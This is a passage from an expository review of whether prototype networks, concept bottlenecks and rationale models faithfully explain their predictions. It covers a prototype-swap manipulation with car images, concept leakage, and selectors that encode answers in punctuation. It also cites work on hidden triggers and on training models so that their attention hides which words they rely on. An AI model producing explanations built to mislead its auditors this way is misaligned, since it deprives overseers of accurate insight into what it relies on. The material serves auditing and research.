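Baniecki and Biecek changed the source of the prototypes and left the test photographs unchanged. They used ProtoViT, a newer prototype network with a Transformer encoder. Each of its prototypes covers up to four small patches, and similarity runs from −4 to 4. After training it to recognise the 200 bird species, they replaced its prototypes with the closest matches from photographs of cars. For comparison, they did the same with photographs of 13 other bird species, including the bald eagle and the king penguin. The table gives the accuracy on birds, averaged over five runs.

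| Encoder | Prototypes from the training birds | Prototypes from other bird species | Prototypes from cars |
|---|---|---|---|
| CaiT-XXS-24 | 87.2% | 85.6% | 85.7% |
| DeiT-Small | 86.1% | 84.2% | 83.6% |
| DeiT-Tiny | 84.5% | 79.7% | 77.8% |

With the CaiT encoder, the car prototypes lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, no more than prototypes from unfamiliar birds did. The resulting accuracy of 85.7% is almost identical to the 85.8% that ProtoViT's designers had published for the ordinary model, so a buyer who compared the two figures would notice nothing wrong. With the smallest encoder, DeiT-Tiny, accuracy fell by 6.7 points. Simply projecting onto cars during training had worked much worse, reducing accuracy by about 12.5 points on average. Baniecki and Biecek suggest that this larger drop may be why the problem had gone unnoticed.

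A simplified version of the network shows how such a swap can work. Suppose that the network compares every prototype with the same latent patch $z$ and that all vectors have length one, so that similarity is the dot product $p_j \cdot z$. The score for a species is then

$$\sum_j w_j \,(p_j \cdot z) = \Big(\sum_j w_j\, p_j\Big) \cdot z$$

and the prototypes affect it only through the combined vector in brackets. If the car prototypes point in enough different directions, the last layer can combine them with new weights into nearly the same vector, and the score hardly changes. In the real network, each prototype has its own best-matching patch, so the replacement is not exact. Baniecki and Biecek do note that retraining the last layer can correct errors caused by the substitution.

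High accuracy is therefore evidence that the encoder separates the species and that the last layer can use the similarities, but it is very weak evidence that the pictures show what the network responds to. If the network does almost as well with pictures of cars, little of its accuracy depends on the prototypes being parts of birds. This comparison resembles Wiegreffe and Pinter's test with uniform attention weights. The original pictures may still have been meaningful, since an ordinary ProtoViT could really be matching heads with heads even though another set of prototypes would support nearly the same predictions.

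Each new prototype is also still the vector of the car patch that people see, so an auditor who ran that patch through the encoder would get the stored vector back. The auditor would need to ask which photographs the designers allowed as sources. A whole car would reveal the manipulation, but a small crop of dark paintwork may not, and prototypes from unfamiliar birds would be even harder to catch. Chen and colleagues require each prototype to come from its own species, which prevents both substitutions, but a buyer can confirm that a seller followed this rule only by seeing the source photographs and their labels. Baniecki and Biecek acknowledge that the manipulation doesn't apply to designs without a projection step, such as PIP-Net.

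Baniecki and Biecek found that a hidden trigger in an image can change a model's prediction while the explanation still looks ordinary. In *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019) found that a model can be trained so that its attention weights hide its reliance on certain words.

### Visual confirmation bias

Some of the matches between birds and cars look almost reasonable. One prototype seemed to connect black wings with black car doors, and another orange feathers with orange paint. The main reason given for identifying a least auklet, a small seabird, was that its eye scored 3.23 out of 4 for similarity to a headlight. Both are round and shiny, and a person who expects a match will soon think of a shared feature like that.

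Baniecki and Biecek call this visual confirmation bias. They warn that the connections they describe are only guesses about what the network learned. They think people make the same kind of guess when the prototypes are real birds of the right species, but then nothing looks odd enough to make them doubt their guess.

In *HIVE*, Kim, Meister and colleagues (2021) measured how people respond to such explanations, recruiting 50 people online for each of 19 studies. In the bird studies, they left out the species names so participants had to rely on the explanations. One task showed a single prediction with its explanation and asked whether the prediction was correct. With ProtoPNet, participants accepted 73.2% of correct predictions and 53.6% of incorrect ones. With ProtoTree, which arranges prototypes in a decision tree, they accepted 66.0% of correct predictions and 62.8% of incorrect ones.

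Participants accepted 53.6% of incorrect bird predictions with ProtoPNet's explanations and 67.2% with heat maps from Grad-CAM, a post-hoc method, so the problem is not unique to prototypes. The ProtoPNet figure is close to what guessing would give, so it is better evidence that the explanations failed to expose errors than that they were strongly persuasive.

In another task, participants saw a photograph with four possible species, each with its own explanation, and chose the one they thought was correct. On photographs the model had classified correctly, they succeeded 54.5% of the time with ProtoPNet and 33.8% with ProtoTree, compared with 25% for guessing. Participants also rated how similar the matched patches looked. Their ratings had a correlation of only 0.06 with ProtoTree's similarity scores, and Kim and colleagues found no statistically significant relationship for ProtoPNet.

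The participants were not bird experts, and the explanations were simpler than the originals. Davoodi, Mohammadizadehsamakosh and Komeili (2023), in *On the Interpretability of Part-Prototype Based Classifiers*, object that Kim and colleagues hid the similarity scores and asked for fine-grained ratings, which people interpret differently. They also criticise the rectangles that ProtoPNet draws around its matches. In one of their examples, the rectangle includes part of the bird but the heat map highlights the background, so a person would naturally assume that the network had matched part of the bird.

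### How often ordinary training misleads

The car experiment does not show how often ordinary training produces a misleading model. Baniecki and Biecek searched for a bad set of prototypes, so their success rate measures only how well that search works.

Davoodi and colleagues tested ordinary models, training six kinds of prototype network on images of birds, cars and a small set of cats, dogs and other animals without trying to corrupt them. Online workers saw an important prototype next to the patch that the network had matched with it, and judged whether the two showed the same concept. They accepted 43.0% of the matches from the best network, TesNet, 40.4% from ProtoPNet and 31.7% from the worst, ProtoPool. Workers found more of the prototypes acceptable on their own, 95.2% for TesNet and 65.5% for ProtoPNet. People looking at these explanations would therefore often see a sensible prototype,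 such as a wing or a head, paired with a patch that doesn't resemble it.

These figures are low, but they measure plausibility, not faithfulness. Workers would accept a match that looks right even if the network were responding to something else, such as compression marks, so the study can't count such cases.

An ordinary prototype explanation can also mislead by leaving things out. ProtoPNet has 2,000 prototypes for birds, and people usually see only the few with the highest similarity. *Formal Abductive Latent Explanations for Prototype-Based Networks* (Soria, Chihani and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the problem with an invented network that uses five prototypes to tell emperor penguins from royal penguins.

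| Prototype | Weight for emperor | Weight for royal | Similarity in first image | Similarity in second image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emperor beak | 10 | 0 | 1 | 6 |
| Emperor's yellow neck patch | 10 | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| Black back and white belly | 7 | 5 | 1 | 1 |
| Royal beak | 0 | 10 | 8 | 8 |
| Royal's yellow crests | 0 | 15 | 2 | 2 |

For the first image, the emperor penguin scores $10 \times 1 + 10 \times 3 + 7 \times 1 = 47$ and the royal penguin scores 115. For the second image, the royal penguin still scores 115, but the emperor penguin scores 137. If the screen shows only the top prototype, it shows a royal penguin's beak with a similarity of 8 for both images, even though the network classifies the second bird as an emperor penguin. This happens without any tampering, and every number on the screen is correct.

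Soria and colleagues propose showing enough of the comparisons between prototypes and patches to guarantee the prediction, so that no image matching the explanation could be assigned to another class. *Beyond $L_2$* (2026) extends their method to other prototype designs. The guarantee covers only the calculation from the latent patches onward, so it can't establish that the vector behind a picture of a beak represents a beak.

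How much a short list of prototypes leaves out depends on the network. Davoodi and colleagues kept only the 10 prototypes with the highest similarity and checked whether the prediction stayed the same. ProtoPNet usually reached its original decision with relatively few prototypes. ProtoPool made the same decision for only 12% of the bird photographs with 10 prototypes, and for 39% with 100 of its 202. An explanation that shows only ProtoPool's top 10 therefore usually doesn't account for the prediction.

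Baniecki and Biecek also reply to the objection that their results require an attacker. Medical images already contain features that coincide with a diagnosis without causing it, and networks learn to use these shortcuts during ordinary training. The x-ray network that relied on the printed word "portable" is an example. A prototype might have exposed that shortcut, because the word would have appeared in the picture. Compression marks or one scanner's characteristic noise are harder to see, so a person would probably attribute the match to whatever tissue is in the patch.

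The reply is convincing that explanations can mislead without any malice. Hoffmann and colleagues' compression experiment shows one way this can happen, though they created that shortcut on purpose. None of this evidence shows how often it happens in real medical classifiers. A hospital could get some idea of its own risk by saving the same scans at two quality settings and comparing the similarity scores. Large differences would mean that the network responds to something people can't see in the scans.

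### Why labelled concepts may be harder to manipulate

Baniecki and Biecek think concept bottlenecks are better protected against this kind of manipulation. A bottleneck has no projection step where someone could swap birds for cars. Training compares each concept score with a label, such as whether the bird in the photograph has blue wings, and the concept's name stays the same. They argue that if the network predicts a species from a shortcut, the shortcut will at least have a name that a person can question.

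A named score is also easier to check than a picture. If the score for a bone spur is high, a radiologist can look for one, and a hospital with its own labelled x-rays can count how often the score is wrong.

This argument is based on the design, as Baniecki and Biecek did not attack a concept bottleneck. They knew of no work on hidden triggers in such models and recommend that others look for them. They also expect more sophisticated attacks on newer bottlenecks that generate their concepts and labels automatically, without a person checking each label. Even with careful labels, Sinha and colleagues could erase concepts by slightly altering the image, and a concept score that matches its label well can still carry other information that the predictor uses.

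## Checking whether concept scores carry hidden information

A score labelled "red wing" can be high for every bird with a red wing and low for every other bird, while its exact value still contains information about the beak or the species. Researchers call this extra information leakage. Comparing the scores with the photographs won't reveal it, because the scores correctly separate birds with red wings from those without. Leakage matters because the predictor may use the extra information, in which case the label "red wing" doesn't accurately describe what the model relied on.

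### Training and correcting a concept bottleneck

Each training example has an input $x$, yes-or-no labels $c$ for the concepts, and the right answer $y$. In the simplest design, the encoder $g$ turns the input into one score per concept and the predictor $f$ turns the scores into an answer. Training can then minimise a sum of two errors:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x)),\, y\big) + \lambda\, \mathcal{L}_c\big(g(x),\, c\big)$$

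The first term penalises wrong answers, the second penalises wrong concept scores, and $\lambda$ sets how much the second term counts. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (Espinosa Zarlenga, 2026) lists three ways to use these terms. Joint training minimises their sum, so the penalty for wrong answers also affects the concept scores. Sequential training trains the encoder first, then trains the predictor on the encoder's unrounded scores. Independent training trains the predictor on the true concept labels, which are all zeros and ones, and the predictor receives the encoder's scores only after the two are combined.

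Correcting a concept score by hand can repair a mistake, but it can also give the model information it hasn't detected. In Koh and colleagues' example, a radiologist who already knows about a bone spur can enter it before the model detects it. Related concepts often have to change together. In the bird data, the 112 attributes form 28 groups, such as the possible wing colours, and Espinosa Zarlenga corrects a whole group at once.

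### A red wing worth one bit

Suppose two bird species are equally common and both always have red wings. The model scores "red wing" at 0.7 for species A and 0.9 for species B. With a threshold of 0.5, it detects the red wing in every photograph.

Mutual information, written $I$, measures how much knowing one quantity reduces uncertainty about another. Before seeing anything, a person has one bit of uncertainty about the species, as with a coin toss. The true concept $C$ is the same for both species and removes none of it. The score $\hat{C}$ removes all of it:

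$$I(C; Y) = 1 - 1 = 0, \qquad I(\hat{C}; Y) = 1 - 0 = 1 \text{ bit}$$

A predictor can easily exploit this. If it computes the logit for species B as $z = 50\,(\hat{c} - 0.8)$, the result is −5 for the first species and +5 for the second, so the predicted probabilities of species B are 0.007 and 0.993. The predictor classifies every bird correctly, but the only reason shown to the user is a red wing, which both species have.

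Now a birdwatcher confirms that the wing is red and sets the score to 1. The logit becomes 10 for every bird, so the model always answers species B. Its accuracy falls from 100% to 50%, even though the correction was true and agreed with what the model had already detected. Using the 95th percentile of the scores instead of 1 would not help, because the 95th percentile is 0.9, the score of species B.

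Joint training favors this arrangement. With $\lambda = 1$ and the usual logarithmic errors, scores of 0.7 and 0.9 give a concept error of 0.231 and an answer error of 0.007, for a total of 0.238. Perfect scores of 1 for both species reduce the concept error to zero, but then the predictor has to guess the species, which gives an answer error of 0.693. A larger $\lambda$ pushes the two scores closer together, to 0.98 and 0.99 for instance, but unequal scores still give a lower total error because the predictor can magnify the smaller difference with a larger weight.

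*There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) makes the general argument. The concept term rewards a score for predicting its concept and never penalises it for containing anything else. The layer therefore limits how many numbers reach the predictor, but not what they contain. For a true bottleneck, the score would have to tell us nothing more about the image once we know the true concept:

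$$I(\hat{C}_i; X \mid C_i) = 0$$

In the example, this quantity is at least one bit.

### Two measures of leakage

Concept-task leakage is the information that a score gives about the answer beyond what the true concept gives. Inter-concept leakage is the information that two scores give about each other beyond what the two true concepts do:

$$I(\hat{C}_i; Y) - I(C_i; Y), \qquad I(\hat{C}_i; \hat{C}_j) - I(C_i; C_j)$$

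The red-wing concept has a concept-task leakage of one bit. If its score were also higher for birds with long beaks, even though wing colour and beak length are unrelated, there would be inter-concept leakage too. Espinosa Zarlenga defines inter-concept leakage slightly differently, comparing one concept's score with the other's true label. When scores vary continuously, both kinds of leakage have to be estimated, which is harder if the model represents each concept by a long vector.

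Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring What Matters*, computed average leakage for four designs on an artificial task where they knew the true rule. The models sorted pictures of fictional robots into "Glorps" and "Drents" by their body parts. For the feet, the rule depended only on whether they were pointy or flat, but the concept list named six particular foot shapes, as annotators might plausibly do after seeing a limited sample. In the test pictures, 40% of the robots had one of four new foot shapes that the list could not describe.

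Besides the standard concept bottleneck, they tested one with concept embeddings, which represents each concept by a learned vector, and a probabilistic one, which treats that vector as uncertain. The fourth, ECBM, learns to detect the concepts and predict the answer together. The table shows each model's leakage values alongside the results of two kinds of correction.

| Model | Concept-task leakage | Inter-concept leakage | Accuracy change, model's own answers entered | Accuracy change, true answers entered |
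|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 0.0523 | 0.0124 | 0.0 points | +27.7 points |
| Concept embeddings | 0.0982 | 0.0240 | −18.0 points | +9.3 points |
| Probabilistic concepts | 0.1084 | 0.0414 | −17.7 points | −6.7 points |
| ECBM | 0.0017 | 0.0000 | −6.0 points | +3.5 points |

The leakage values come from a single training run, so small differences between them mean little. The accuracy changes are averages over ten runs and apply only to the robots whose concepts were corrected.

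ECBM has near-zero values on both measures, yet its design is the least restrictive of the four. It computes one encoding of the picture and, until someone makes a correction, predicts the answer directly from that encoding. Information about the answer can therefore bypass the concept scores. Both measures cover only those scores, so a low value is reassuring only if everything the predictor uses passes through them.

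### Feeding a model its own answers

To test whether a model uses the extra information, Skirzyński and colleagues replaced its concept probabilities with its own yes-or-no answers. A probability of 0.7, for example, became "present". This doesn't change which concepts the model reports as present, so a drop in accuracy means that the model relied on more than the yes-or-no values. In the red-wing example, this test would reduce accuracy to 50%.

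The standard model's accuracy did not change. Its scores contain some leaked information, but its predictor was trained on true yes-or-no labels and does not benefit from the leaked information. ECBM had almost no measured leakage but lost 6 points of accuracy, and 11.2 points with a concept list that matched the true rule. After any correction, ECBM switches from the picture to the concept scores and loses any information that only the picture provided.

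The decimals can also carry legitimate information. A score of 0.55 for "has knees" may express uncertainty, which is lost when the score is rounded to "present". The robots in this test are especially sensitive to such rounding, because Skirzyński and colleagues corrected a robot only when new concept values had more than a 20% chance of changing the answer. If a model gives knees a probability of 0.55 and would change its answer without them, that chance is 45%. The 18-point drop for concept embeddings therefore probably overstates how much that model relies on hidden information.

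Corrections can also fail for reasons unrelated to leakage. The robots' knees were practically invisible at the resolution the models received, so the probabilistic model's concept detector could not recognise them. This model learns one vector for "present" and another for "absent" by matching them to the detector, and for knees the two vectors came out nearly identical. Marking a robot's knees as present therefore hardly changes anything.

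In another experiment, the designers forbade a negative weight on knees, as a clinician might rule out a relationship that seems implausible. The true weight was negative, so the constraint set it to zero. The standard model then gained only 1 to 2 points from correcting every concept, instead of about 8, although its training accuracy had barely fallen.

The result also depends on who makes the corrections. A simulated expert and a language model each answered about 80% of the concept questions correctly. Yet across the list that matched the true rule and the incomplete list combined, the standard model got 42% of the possible benefit from the expert's corrections and 11% from the language model's. The expert was 80% accurate on every concept, but the language model's answers about knees, the concept that most often needed correcting, were no better than chance. When Skirzyński and colleagues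 swapped only the answers about knees, the results swapped too. A tester should therefore check how accurate the corrections are on the concepts that change the answer before blaming a model for a failed correction.

### Concepts labelled by machine

Few datasets have human labels for every concept, so many designers get labels from another model. A "label-free" concept bottleneck uses CLIP, which scores how well a phrase matches a picture. Skirzyński and colleagues used two sets of real photographs to compare this design with bottlenecks trained on human labels.

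On skin lesions, correcting every concept raised the accuracy of the model with clinicians' labels from 69.0% to 83.8%. The label-free model's accuracy fell from 69.7% to about 60% when only some concepts were corrected, then returned to 68.8% when all of them were. On 25 bird species, correcting every concept raised the human-labelled model's accuracy from 39.6% to 70.6% and lowered the label-free model's from 84.8% to 44.5%.

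The bird result comes from one run, and noisy human labels limited the accuracy of the first model. Still, anyone comparing only the initial accuracies would choose the label-free model, which scored much higher, even though giving it true information about the birds cut its accuracy almost in half.

The robot results show more clearly why this happens. With one automatically chosen set of concepts, the label-free model's accuracy fell by 7.8 points whether the scores were replaced with the true values or with the model's own answers. With another set, it fell by 5.2 points in both cases. So the damage came from overwriting the scores, as one would expect if the predictor depended on information hidden in them.

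### Wrong detection is a separate fault

A concept score can also fail to track its concept. In *On the Faithfulness of Post-Hoc Concept Bottleneck Models*, Schmalwasser, Blunk and colleagues (2026) studied bottlenecks added to a trained network. The network stays fixed, and only a small layer learns to turn its internal values into concept scores. They call concept detection faithful if it minimises the expected error against the true concepts on the task the model will be used for. This is narrower than asking whether a readout reflects how the model reached its output.

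High accuracy on the final task doesn't establish faithful detection, because even random "concepts" can support good predictions. Suppose a network's internal state consists of two numbers, $a_1$ and $a_2$. A designer labels $s_1 = a_1 + a_2$ "red wing" and $s_2 = a_1 - a_2$ "long beak", although neither sum has anything to do with birds' wings or beaks. The predictor can recover the original state exactly:

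$$a_1 = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 + s_2), \qquad a_2 = \tfrac{1}{2}(s_1 - s_2)$$

It can then classify as well as the original network did. Schmalwasser and colleagues prove a general version of this result for networks whose internal states vary in only $m$ independent directions and whose final layer is linear. With at least $m$ random concepts, a suitable predictor can reproduce the original output for every input. Since $m$ may be much smaller than the number of internal values, a modest list of meaningless concepts could be enough.

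They trace wrong detection to two causes. When designers learn the concepts from a separate set of pictures, those pictures may look different from the ones in the task. Under standard assumptions, a known result limits the damage:

$$J_{\text{task}} \le J_{\text{aux}} + \tfrac{1}{2}\hat{d} + \Omega + \lambda_{\text{ideal}}$$

Here $J_{\text{task}}$ and $J_{\text{aux}}$ are the concept errors on the task pictures and on the separate pictures, and $\hat{d}$ measures how different the two sets are. $\Omega$ accounts for limited data, and $\lambda_{\text{ideal}}$ is the error of the best shared detector. To estimate $\hat{d}$, one can train a simple classifier to tell the two sets of pictures apart. If it succeeds easily, the concept scores deserve less trust. A hospital could do this without labelling any concepts, as long as the seller discloses the pictures used to learn the concepts.

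The other cause is systematic error in labels from a vision-language model. Random errors can cancel out over many pictures, but if the model always assigns "sky" and "clouds" together, the bottleneck learns to detect clouds in a clear sky.

Schmalwasser and colleagues write that these problems persist even without leakage. In an extreme case, a detector that gives every bird a score of 0.5 leaks no information but also fails to detect the concept. A detector can also leak information while detecting the concept as well as possible. Suppose leaves hide the wing in every photograph, and 70% of species A and 90% of species B have red wings. A detector that recognises the species from the head should give 0.7 for A and 0.9 for B, the best available estimates. These scores reveal the species with certainty, while the true wing colour would provide only about 0.05 bits of information about it.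 A tester therefore needs to check detection and leakage separately.

### Do the remedies make corrections work?

The simplest remedy is to train the predictor on true yes-or-no concept values, so it never learns to use the decimals. Corrections then work well because a corrected value is the kind of input the predictor was trained on. When the concept list matched the true rule, perfect corrections raised the standard robot model from 84.5% to 92.0%, compared with 88% for an ordinary network.

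With the incomplete list, the model's accuracy rose from 77.6% to 85.7% but stayed below the ordinary network's. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model was right on only 77% of the robots with new foot shapes, compared with 92% of the others, because corrections can't supply a concept that isn't on the list.

*There Was Never a Bottleneck* proposes limiting the information directly, by adding a term to the training error that penalises each score for containing anything about the input beyond its own concept. In the red-wing example, this would push the two scores together, so a correction would no longer destroy hidden information. But the model would also lose its only means of telling the two species apart, so this remedy has the same weakness when the list is incomplete.

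Designers can instead allow extra information and train the model to cope with corrections. The model with concept embeddings received random corrections during training. With the incomplete robot list, its accuracy started at 85.8%, well above the standard model's, and reached 87.6% when every concept was corrected. With concepts labelled by CLIP, its accuracy was 84.8% both before and after correction. The corrections did little harm or good here, partly because the procedure selected only about 5% of robots for correction.

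### The case for letting information leak

Espinosa Zarlenga argues that trying to remove all leakage is a mistake, because almost every concept list is incomplete in practice. If a list for classifying animals leaves out scales, a model that receives only the listed concepts can't reliably recognise reptiles, however well it detects those concepts. Formally, a list is incomplete when $I(Y; X \mid C) > 0$, meaning that the input still contains information about the answer once the concepts are known. That information must either reach the predictor by another route or go unused. Eliminating leakage therefore makes the model less accurate, and users tend to put accuracy first.

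Under this argument, leakage is "benign" only if it meets two conditions. The extra information $R$ must supply what the concept list lacks, and each concept's contribution must stay in the part of the representation that a correction changes. The red-wing score fails the second condition because the same number holds both the concept and the species. If the model stored the species in a separate number, someone could set the wing score to 1 without erasing the species information.

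To encourage this separation, Espinosa Zarlenga adds a training term for the error that remains when every concept has its true value:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{int}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\mathcal{L}_y\big(f(g(x \mid C := c)),\, y\big)\big]$$

The notation $g(x \mid C := c)$ means the encoder's output after someone has corrected all the concepts. A model that encodes the species in the wing score now performs worse, because the correction erases the difference between 0.7 and 0.9. It does better if it stores that information where the correction doesn't affect it and uses the corrected concepts as they are.

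The main experiment used only 22 of the 112 bird attributes as concepts. One model received those concepts plus 500 unlabelled numbers that could carry any information. The comparison model was a strictly trained bottleneck with the same 22 concepts.

| | 22 concepts only | 22 concepts and 500 unlabelled numbers |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy on species | 47.61% | 73.31% |
| Concept detection (ROC-AUC, where 50% is chance) | 93.90% | 93.65% |

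The leaky model detected the concepts about equally well, was far more accurate, and improved when someone corrected it. Without the extra training term, large models of this kind barely responded to corrections.

Espinosa Zarlenga also compared each model's five largest weights for each species. On average, the leaky model with the extra term shared 4.31 of the five with the strict one. Two strict bottlenecks trained from different random starts shared 4.45, and the leaky model without the extra term shared only 2.01 with the strict one. If the strict model's use of concepts counts as interpretable, the argument goes, the leaky model's should too. Both give a user the same partial explanation, but the leaky one predicts much better.

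This is a strong case against treating leakage as proof that corrections will fail, but it is less convincing as a defence of the readout. Little can be inferred from the five largest weights about the combined effect of 500 unlabelled numbers. If five concepts contribute 2 points each to a species' score and 500 other numbers contribute 0.05 each, the concepts have the largest individual effects but supply only 10 of the 35 points. The gap of almost 26 percentage points in accuracy also shows that many of the answers depend on the unlabelled numbers.

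Espinosa Zarlenga replies that a strict model can't fully explain its predictions either when the list is incomplete, but this conflates explaining why the bird belongs to its species with explaining why the model gave its answer. A strict bottleneck can't explain the species because it lacks some of the relevant concepts, but it can explain the model's answer, which depends only on the listed concepts. Someone who wants the best prediction and the option to correct it may reasonably prefer the leaky model. But someone who must state the grounds for a decision, like the judge in Jacovi and Goldberg's example, needs to know how much of the answer came from outside the named concepts.

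Espinosa Zarlenga accepts that leakage can make corrections fail when the data change, and does not try to rebut the concern that it helps models learn shortcuts. The robots illustrate the first problem. Skirzyński and colleagues found that a simple classifier trained on robots with unfamiliar feet could read the shape of the feet from the concept embeddings with 99% accuracy. A classifier trained only on familiar feet managed between 30% and 90%, depending on the run, so a predictor trained on the old shapes couldn't reliably use the leaked information.

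### Language models built around concepts

Skirzyński and colleagues count "typed decision models" among the concept bottlenecks built with language models. A language model answers fixed questions about an input, and a rule written by a developer turns the answers into a decision, such as whether a software agent may take its next action. If the rule uses only the chosen answers, it can't exploit information hidden in the decimals of their probabilities. A rule that also uses the probabilities could let in extra information, though no training process would discover and exploit it, because the rule is written by hand.

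Steerling, the 8-billion-parameter model from Guide Labs, is a much more ambitious attempt. It has about 33,700 named concepts, covering topics such as ranked-choice voting as well as features like tone. For each token, the main network computes a hidden state $h$, and the concept module splits it into three parts:

$$h = \hat{k} + \hat{u} + \varepsilon, \qquad \hat{k} = \sum_i k_i K_i$$

The vector $\hat{k}$ is a sum over the named concepts, where $k_i$ is a score between 0 and 1 and $K_i$ is a learned vector for that concept. The part $\hat{u}$ is a similar sum over a much larger set of "unknown" concepts without names, and $\varepsilon$ is whatever remains. The output layer is linear and has one vector $w_y$ for each possible next token $y$, so the token's score splits in the same way:

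$$\text{score}(y) = w_y \cdot \hat{k} \;+\; w_y \cdot \hat{u} \;+\; w_y \cdot \varepsilon$$

Suppose a token scores 3.0, with 1.2 from named concepts, 1.5 from unknown ones and 0.3 from the remainder. The named concepts supply 40% of the score. If one named concept's vector contributes 2 points at full strength, raising that concept from 0.2 to 0.7 increases the score by exactly 1 point.

This exactness is weaker evidence than it seems. The module calculates the remainder as $\varepsilon = h - \hat{k} - \hat{u}$, so the three parts add up to $h$ whatever the concept vectors are. Random vectors with random names would give an equally exact breakdown. The sum also restores the whole hidden state, so in normal use the module labels some of the information without removing any. Madsen and colleagues recognise that the model could rely mostly on the remainder, which would make the breakdown "algebraically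 exact but practically vacuous". To reduce this reliance, they randomly drop values from the remainder during training.

Information can also bypass the labelled concepts through the unknown concepts, which are deliberately trained to match the hidden state minus what the labelled concepts should contribute. Madsen and colleagues report that models trained with more computation send a larger share of each prediction through concepts than through the remainder. If "concepts" includes the unknown ones, that share could be high even when the labelled concepts contribute little. A buyer should therefore ask for separate shares for the labelled concepts, the unknown concepts and the remainder, measured on the kind of text the model will handle.

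To produce the concept names, a language model attached short tags to 44 million passages, software grouped about 14 million distinct tags by meaning, and a language model named the groups. Guide Labs then trained a smaller model to label the entire training text. A language-model judge rated its labels on new passages at 2.94 out of 5 on average, where 2 means the concept is at least minimally present. Human ratings in earlier stages were about 0.4 points higher than the judge's, so the true quality may be somewhat better.

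Guide Labs also tested the names with human annotators. Nine annotators saw lists of words that were unusually common in passages with a given concept, but not the concept's name. They recognised a concept in 55% of responses and judged the list incoherent in 17%. In a second round, eight annotators rated how well different names fitted the words for 34 concepts. The automatic names averaged 3.98 out of 5 and names written by other people averaged 3.50. Names borrowed from related concepts scored 2.72 or less.

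The automatic names evidently describe the word lists well, at least in this small sample. But the lists come from the labelled training text, and Guide Labs fixed the names before the model existed, so the study can't show what information the model's score for a concept carries after training. Guide Labs has a separate check for that, in which a language model judges whether the tokens a concept promotes most strongly match its name. But a "sports" concept could pass this check with "goal" and "league" as its top tokens and still carry information about gender.

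The training labels also leave the scores for individual tokens loosely determined. A label applies to a whole passage, and the model combines its token scores into the probability that the concept appears at least once:

$$k^{\text{passage}} = 1 - \prod_t (1 - k_t)$$

A score of 0.95 on a single token fits a label as well as a score of 0.02 on each of 150 tokens, since $1 - 0.98^{150}$ is also about 0.95. A user who asks which concept influenced a particular word is therefore relying on a token's score even though no one labelled individual tokens.

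These results all come from the company that built the model and chose the judge. An outside tester could apply the concept-task measure to Steerling by having people label a few thousand passages for sports and for the gender of the person described. If the model's sports score gives more information about gender than the human sports labels do, the score is leaking information about gender, and editing the score would not reveal the leak.

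## Checking whether text selectors and named modules do their stated jobs

The choice of words in a rationale can carry extra information, just as the decimals of a concept score can. In a rationale model, also called a select-then-predict model, a selector keeps a few words of the text as the rationale, and a predictor computes the answer from those words alone. *Rationalizing Transformer Predictions via End-To-End Differentiable Self-Training* (2025) credits this design, which comes from Lei and colleagues, with "ensuring that the selected words were responsible for the classification". The predictor does use only the selected words, but the selector reads the entire text before choosing them.

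### What the exclusion guarantee covers

The selector $m$ reads the text $x$ and gives each word a zero or a one. The predictor $f$ receives each word's vector multiplied by that number:

$$\hat{y} = f\big(m(x) \odot x\big)$$

The predictor receives a blank in place of each word the selector marks with a zero. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2021) call this "certification of exclusion" in *Understanding Interlocking Dynamics of Cooperative Rationalization*, meaning that unselected input contributes nothing to the prediction. Replacing every unselected word would not change the output, as long as the selection stayed the same. Attention weights don't guarantee this, because the encoder has already mixed information from different words before the weights are applied.

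The guarantee is limited because $x$ appears twice in the formula. Changing an unselected word can change $m(x)$, and therefore which words the predictor receives. If someone replaces "dreadful" with "wonderful" in an unselected sentence, the selector may keep different words elsewhere and the answer may change, even though the predictor never received either adjective. The blanks also reveal the positions of the selected words, which gives the selector another way to pass information to the predictor.

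### A code made of punctuation

Suppose every review in a dataset contains at least one comma and one full stop. The selector reads a review, works out whether it is positive, and keeps a single comma if it is and a single full stop if it isn't. The predictor learns that a comma means positive. If the selector judges every review correctly, the predictor is right every time, even though punctuation has nothing to do with the reviewers' opinions. With equally many positive and negative reviews, the mutual information is

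$$I(Y;\ \text{comma in the text}) = 0, \qquad I(Y;\ \text{mark that the selector kept}) = 1 \text{ bit}$$

The selector supplied that entire bit of information. One could still call the comma a faithful explanation of the predictor's answer, since the predictor relies on it, but it doesn't explain how the model as a whole judged the review.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (2019) describes this code, with the two marks the other way round, and another that keeps only the first word of a text for one class and only the last word for the other. It calls the failure degeneration. Such codes meet two common requirements for a rationale: it should be short, and it should be enough to predict the answer. They fail a third requirement, comprehensiveness, which says that the unselected words should be a worse basis for the prediction than the selected ones. If $R$ is the rationale and $R^c$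 the rest of the text, the condition is

$$H(Y \mid R^c) \ge H(Y \mid R) + h$$

for some margin $h$, where $H$ is the uncertainty that remains about the answer. In the punctuation example both uncertainties are zero, because all the praise and complaints are still in the rest of the text.

The paper's remedy is to build this condition into training. It adds a third network, which is trained to predict the answer from the unselected words, and penalises the selector when that network does too well. One beer review in the paper describes a beer that "looks pretty gross" and has "no head, no lacing". A model without the third network kept a full stop followed by "looks", plus "no" twice. The full model kept "cloudy", "lots", "pretty gross" and "no lacing".

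Comprehensiveness is hard to meet when every sentence of a text repeats the verdict, because any short selection leaves evidence behind. Meeting it also doesn't rule out a selection that contains both real evidence and a code.

### How joint training produces codes

Training gives the selector no labels for which words to keep. It adjusts both the selector and the predictor only to reduce the predictor's error. Suppose that early in training the selector happens to keep a full stop in 55 of 100 positive reviews and 45 of 100 negative ones. The predictor can lower its error slightly by treating a full stop as a weak sign of a positive review. Training then lowers the error further by making the selector keep full stops in more positive reviews, and the chance difference grows into a code for positive reviews.

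Liu, Niu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Adversarial Cooperative Rationalization* that this can happen even when the dataset has no misleading correlations. Training estimates $P(Y \mid Z, g)$, the probability of the answer given the selected words $Z$ and the selector $g$ that picked them. Earlier work treated this as $P(Y \mid Z)$, the probability given the words alone. In the example, the first probability is 0.55 for the full stop and the second is 0.5.

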